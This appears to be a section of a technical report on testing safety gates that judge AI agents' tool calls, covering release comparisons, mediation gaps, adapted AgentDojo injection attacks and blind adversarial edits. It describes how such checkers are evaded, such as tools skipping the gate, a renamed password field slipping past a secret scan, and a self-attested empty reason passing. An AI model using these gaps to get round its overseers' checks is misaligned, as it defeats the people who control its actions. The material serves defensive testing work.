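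Li and colleagues also check whether a mutant's fault caused the test failure. They repeat each test 20 times, and if the relation fails in fewer than 80% of the runs, they attribute the failure to small numerical variations. Testers of guardrail models need a similar precaution, or they will count random label changes as kills and overestimate how well the suite detects faults.

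## What a passing suite shows when the checker changes

A developer who edits a safety checker usually intends one effect and needs to find out what else the edit did. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis* describes this problem for access policies. In its example, a user notices sensitive information on a web page, and an administrator hurriedly changes the policy. When the user reloads the page, the information is gone, but neither knows which other requests now get a different answer. The paper argues that administrators should be able to see every request that changed from "deny" to "permit". It presents Margrave, a set of tools for analysing policies written in XACML.

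### Comparing releases case by case

For Cedar policies, AWS's analysis tool can compare an old and a new version over every possible request. Developers of most other checkers have to rely on stored cases. They run both versions on the same cases with the same facts, and apply the strictness relation with the new version in the stricter role:

$$\text{new}(x) \ge \text{old}(x) \quad \text{for every stored case } x \notin R$$

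Here *R* lists the relaxations the developers intend, and they should write it before running the comparison. Suppose they decide that Zhu and Wang's gate should no longer send a call to review merely because its explanation lists the same type of digest twice, and suppose the suite has one such case for each of its eight kinds of task. Five of these cases should move from review to allow, so *R* has five entries. The other three should stay at review because the tool or the policy requires it. If a sixth case relaxes, the developers hold the release until they have fixed the cause or recorded why they accept it. If only four relax, the edit didn't do what they wanted.

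Expected-outcome tests can't show whether a new specification is more permissive, because a developer who changes the specification normally updates the expected outcomes too. Every test then passes, however much the new specification permits. Comparing the new version's decisions with the old version's still shows every relaxation among the stored cases, because the old decisions don't change.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) calls the result of such a comparison a "decision diff". Its gate also returns allow, review or deny. Before a new policy goes live, developers can run it on a frozen set of cases and inspect those newly allowed, reviewed or denied. They can also run a new rule in shadow mode, where it produces decisions without enforcing them.

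Real traffic includes test cases that nobody thought to write. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a guardrail at Uber that monitors production traffic in shadow mode after deployment. When the team finds legitimate requests that the initial specification didn't cover well, it adds them to the list of permitted requests. Each addition relaxes the guardrail, so it belongs in the record of intended relaxations.

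The comparison should cover every stored case, including those that seem unrelated to the edit. Jing's gate for shell commands required review for every action without a target file. Jing relaxed this rule for commands that only print output. The change affected no case in the 61-case main table, the 78 rows of special-purpose tests or a set of 65 test scripts. But one case inherited from the earlier Windows study, a recursive delete whose quoted argument ended in a space, moved from review to allow. The gate had failed to find the deletion's target, and no one had known that the old rule was catching such failures. Jing then removed the new false allow by blocking the relaxation if any part of the command looks like a path.

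Edits that are harmless individually can also cause problems together. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a guard for a system whose set of active rules grows over time. The guard replays every case in its collection under the current rules and reports a failure if any case gets worse by more than a set amount, even if others improve. According to the paper, replay finds only the regressions that the collection exercises.

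(For a guardrail model with random outputs, one relaxed case proves little, and developers need enough runs to reach one of the three verdicts that *AgentAssay* recommends.)

### Replaying 224 stored attempts

Zhu and Wang made this kind of comparison using explanations written by real language models. On 12 July 2026, four models each wrote explanations for 12 tasks, twice per task, and had one chance to revise each explanation after feedback. Including 32 attempts to repair deliberately faulty explanations, there were 224 attempts in total. The provider returned no response in 21 attempts, and the response was unreadable in 43, leaving 160 usable explanations. Zhu and Wang later ran the current version of their gate on the saved records, without calling any model again.

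The table, worked out from the published counts, shows how the decisions moved.

| Recorded decision | Now allow | Now review | Now deny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 56 | 5 | 4 | 65 |
| Review | 0 | 70 | 47 | 117 |
| Deny | 0 | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Total | 56 | 75 | 93 | 224 |

The decision changed in 56 records, always to a stricter one: 5 from allow to review, 4 from allow to deny and 47 from review to deny. The 56 calls that both versions allowed are separate from these.

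This is useful evidence, but only some of the records contribute much to it. The old version already allowed 65 of the calls, so the new version could not have been more lenient on those. The 64 attempts without a readable explanation add little, because neither version should allow a call when it has no explanation to assess. The remaining 95 records have a readable explanation and a verdict that could have been relaxed, but they all come from the same 12 tasks.

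A stricter checker isn't necessarily a better one. Nine calls lost permission, and the published counts don't show how many of them should have. Across all 224 attempts, the number of decisions that matched the expected one fell from 156 to 152. Developers should therefore read the newly restricted cases too, although wrongly withholding permission is usually a less urgent problem than wrongly granting it.

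The replay also shows what a team should save. Zhu and Wang's files don't contain the models' raw responses or identify the exact code of the old gate, so nobody can rerun the old version to check its recorded decisions. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' gate stores a fingerprint of the policy with every decision, so a tester can replay an old request under the policy that applied at the time. The tester can then tell whether a decision changed because of the checker's code or the policy.

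### Conformance is not safety

Zhu and Wang's suite measures conformance to their specification, so it can't detect a mistake in the specification. Suppose the specification had classed a wrong destination as a reason for review instead of denial. The gate would send an export with a wrong destination to a person for review, and the test would pass because that was the expected outcome. The hard-mutation relation wouldn't catch the mistake, because the testers would have listed the change as soft. Showing that the specification is safe takes other evidence.

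*VeriWeave Govern* shows how much a gate's measured accuracy can depend on the source of the labels. On 60,000 synthetic cases, whose labels encode the same rules the gate enforces, the gate was right 98.9% of the time. On 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, it matched the decisions of two human annotators only 80% of the time. The annotators had not seen the gate's decisions or each other's, and they agreed on all 150. All 30 of the gate's errors were cases it sent to review that both annotators would have allowed.

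Compared with the human labels, the checker erred by being too restrictive. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also encoded equivalent policies in two other engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent, and each made 30 errors of the same kind. Agreement among engines that run equivalent policies is therefore weak evidence that the policy is right. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the annotators in 146 cases, but in three of its four errors it chose review where they chose denial, whereas the rule-based engines were never less restrictive than the annotators on this set.

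Even here, only the labels came from outside the research team. The researchers created the scenarios themselves, so both sets would be missing any kind of request they hadn't thought of.

### How much 96 passes can show

None of the 96 hard-mutation comparisons failed. It is tempting to turn this into a bound on how often the gate would fail in similar comparisons. If the true failure rate is *p* and the comparisons are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

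$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With *n* = 96, the bound is about 3%. But the 96 comparisons come from making 12 changes to each of eight aligned cases. If the 12 changes to each case always passed or failed together, there would be only eight independent observations, and the bound would be about 31%.

The right figure could lie anywhere between these two. A standard correction for grouped data divides the 96 by $1 + 11\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how strongly results within a family are correlated, from 0 to 1. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the suite would be equivalent to about 15 independent comparisons, and the bound would be about 18%. $\rho$ can't be estimated from these results, because there were no failures to show whether failures cluster.

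Zhu and Wang were right to report no confidence intervals, because even the 31% bound would require the eight tasks to be a random sample, and the researchers chose which tasks to write. The gate's failure rate on real traffic could be higher or lower than any of these figures.

More variants of the same tasks would do little to lower the bound. With the family as the unit, a tester would need about 100 separately sampled families with no failures to bring it down to 3%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues use a similar principle for their synthetic benchmark. They generated 30 batches of 2,000 cases and computed their intervals from the batch results, because the 60,000 cases are not independent draws from real use. The resulting interval, 98.8% to 99.0%, still applies only to the kind of cases their generator produces.

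### What the gate takes for granted

The tests give the gate correct facts, but in use the gate depends on the server to look up the right user's authorisation, the current policy and the true risk of each tool. Suppose the server confuses two users and loads a certificate for 500 records when the real user authorised only 100. A call that requests 200 records and correctly claims 200 then satisfies 200 ≤ 200 ≤ 500, so the gate can allow it. Every metamorphic relation still holds, because the gate compares the numbers correctly. Zhu and Wang state that they assume the server ties each lookup to the right person, organisation and session. A new release could break this link even if the gate's code stays the same.

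They also assume complete mediation, meaning that every action must pass through the gate. A suite that calls the gate directly can't test this. If a release adds a tool that skips the gate, all 232 checks still pass. Shaw found a gap of this kind in Oathpost's hook, which failed to consult the policy service when it received very large integers.

Jing measured both the gate's decisions and the scripts' effects on the machine. Without the gate, 25 of 65 test scripts had effects that the policy should have prevented. When the program that runs the scripts checked each one with the gate first and blocked those it denied, the number fell to zero, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. This worked only because the gate received the text of each script. If it had received just the command `bash payload.sh`, it would have had the file's name but no information about what the file does.

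The same experiment showed that the test records need protection too. In a run without the gate, one script emptied the log where the test program was recording results, deleting 47 rows. The remaining log showed no sign of the loss because the program started a new file. Jing now saves a copy of the log before each run and restores it afterwards.

A tester can cover mediation in a release test by sending one forbidden action along every route an agent could take and checking that it has no effect. For Zhu and Wang's gate, the tester would also have to approve a draft, change the policy and confirm that the system decides again before acting. Their study ended when the system created the draft.

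### Attacks that another rule had already stopped

Even a correct result can make a checker seem responsible for an effect that another control produced. For example, Zhu and Wang adapted 12 attacks from AgentDojo. The review rule for high-risk tools already kept all of them from running immediately, so the full gate only changed the decision from review to deny.

The adaptation was also narrow. Zhu and Wang paired four ordinary banking tasks with three goals that an attacker might plant to make the 12 attacks. They left out the tool arguments, the simulated environment and the interaction with a model. Each explanation described its call truthfully. The only contradiction was that the call belonged to a different task from the one the user had authorised, so all 12 denials test the same comparison.

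Outsiders can't currently examine these results further because Zhu and Wang haven't released their code or case-level data. Both are affiliated with Accentrust, which maintains OpenPort, and their gate is designed to work with OpenPort. They disclose this as a potential competing interest. Independent checks matter more when the people who wrote the specification, the gate and the tests have a stake in the outcome, though their affiliation is no reason to think the counts are wrong.

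### Changes written by authors who never saw the checker

The best way to address shared authorship is to have someone else write the test changes. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) argue that defects written by a gate's own author mostly measure the author's consistency, because the author has already thought of them. Their gates judge whether an AI agent has finished a task properly, not whether an action is safe, but they accept or reject work much as safety checkers accept or reject actions.

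Five AI agents received the stated purpose of a task and a finished piece of work that the gate had accepted, but they didn't see the gate. They were asked to edit the work so that it still met the letter of the requirement but defeated its purpose. They wrote 38 edits for ten tasks, which exposed 16 defects in gates that had already shipped. One edit kept the required heading in a confidentiality agreement but reversed the obligation underneath it. Another renamed a password field to `passwd`, so a scan for exposed secrets missed it.

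To keep the authoring agents blind to the gate's code, Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded a fingerprint of the material each agent had seen. If someone later adds the code to the agents' instructions, the fingerprint no longer matches and a test fails.

The repaired gates rejected all 38 edits, as well as 171 mechanical edits that emptied a file or replaced its contents. The team warns that this shows only that those edits can no longer reveal flaws. (Fixing known bugs had similarly little effect on how well Hill's tests covered the rest of the verifier.) So they froze the gates and tried a new kind of edit, which kept a file's structure but removed its substance. The gates accepted 14 of 60 (23%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 35%). Three of the 14 got through because the team had earlier repaired a gate that accepted documents with headings and no text, but had left the same flaw in three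 similar gates.

However, blind authors can mislabel their edits. One agent changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and reported the change as an error, but the gate was right to accept it. The new mechanical edits at first seemed to cause 21 wrong acceptances out of 67, but in seven of these the edited file still met the requirement. For example, one task required tests without fixed waiting times, and deleting the contents of the tests also deleted the waiting times. Someone therefore has to check each apparent failure before counting it.

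The method would also apply to a gate for tool calls. Test writers would get the gate's purpose and a set of aligned cases, and write changes that make each case clearly worse. The tester would then apply the hard-mutation relation to every change that a separate person confirms. If the test writers are language models and a similar model wrote the gate, they may still share its blind spots, as Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge.

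Cases collected for another purpose need the same scrutiny. Jing's gate got all 61 cases in its own table right, but appeared to allow 30 forbidden actions among 216 cases translated from the Windows study. In 11 of the 30, the attack was inside a document or script that the translated command only referred to. Nine were translation errors, such as a protected file placed inside the agent's workspace. The other ten came from a real difference between the gates, because the Windows gate protected certain folders by name and the Linux gate protects areas of the disk. Only those ten could be blind spots in the gate, so reporting all 30 as failures would have been as misleading as reporting only the 61 successes.

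### A comparison that could never fail

Test data can look independent of the checker's input when it is only copied from it. In Jing's tests, a script had extracted the declared files from the commands, so a declared file could never conflict with its command. For `rm report.txt`, for example, the declared file would be `report.txt`.

Data like this would also hide a bad release. If a new version of the gate stopped comparing declared files with affected ones, it would make the same decision as the old version on all these cases. The decision diff would be empty, and the developers would conclude that nothing had changed.

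Jing found the mistake while working out which cases could properly count towards a rate. Counting the cases in which the declaration and the command differed would also have exposed it, because there were none. To make the comparison meaningful, the tester has to supply some declarations from another source, for example by declaring `draft.txt` for a command that deletes `report.txt`.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same weakness inside a checker, and call such a check "self-attested". One of their rules required every passing verdict to give a reason. The program tested for an empty reason with a function that the reason object could redefine, so an empty reason could pass. In an audit, two AI agents that had not written the code found this fault and two similar ones. The blind edits could not have found them, because those edits changed the work being checked and not the code that checks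 it.

### Wording the result

A table in Zhu and Wang's paper gives a "permitted interpretation" for each result. For the 232 metamorphic checks, it is "regression evidence for named transformations". This wording accurately limits the claim to changes that the testers specified and presents the checks as a way to notice when something breaks.

A headline such as "the gate blocked 100% of attacks" would also rest on true counts, but readers would take it as a prediction about new attacks. A better statement gives the counts, says who wrote the cases and from what, lists the relaxations, and names the parts of the system that the tests left out. For Zhu and Wang's gate, it could read:

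The gate gave the specified decision in all 136 test scenarios and passed all 232 metamorphic checks. Its developers based the scenarios on 8 tasks and wrote them from the same specification as the gate. The results show that the gate follows its specification in these scenarios but do not measure how often it would fail in real use. On 224 stored attempts, the gate was stricter than an earlier version in 56 and less strict in none. The earlier version had allowed the call in 9 of those 56. The gate denied 12 attacks adapted from AgentDojo, all of which an existing rule would have sent to review. The tests assumed that the server's facts and the user's identity were correct and that every action passes through the gate. They did not cover what happens after a person approves a draft. The code and case-level data are not public.
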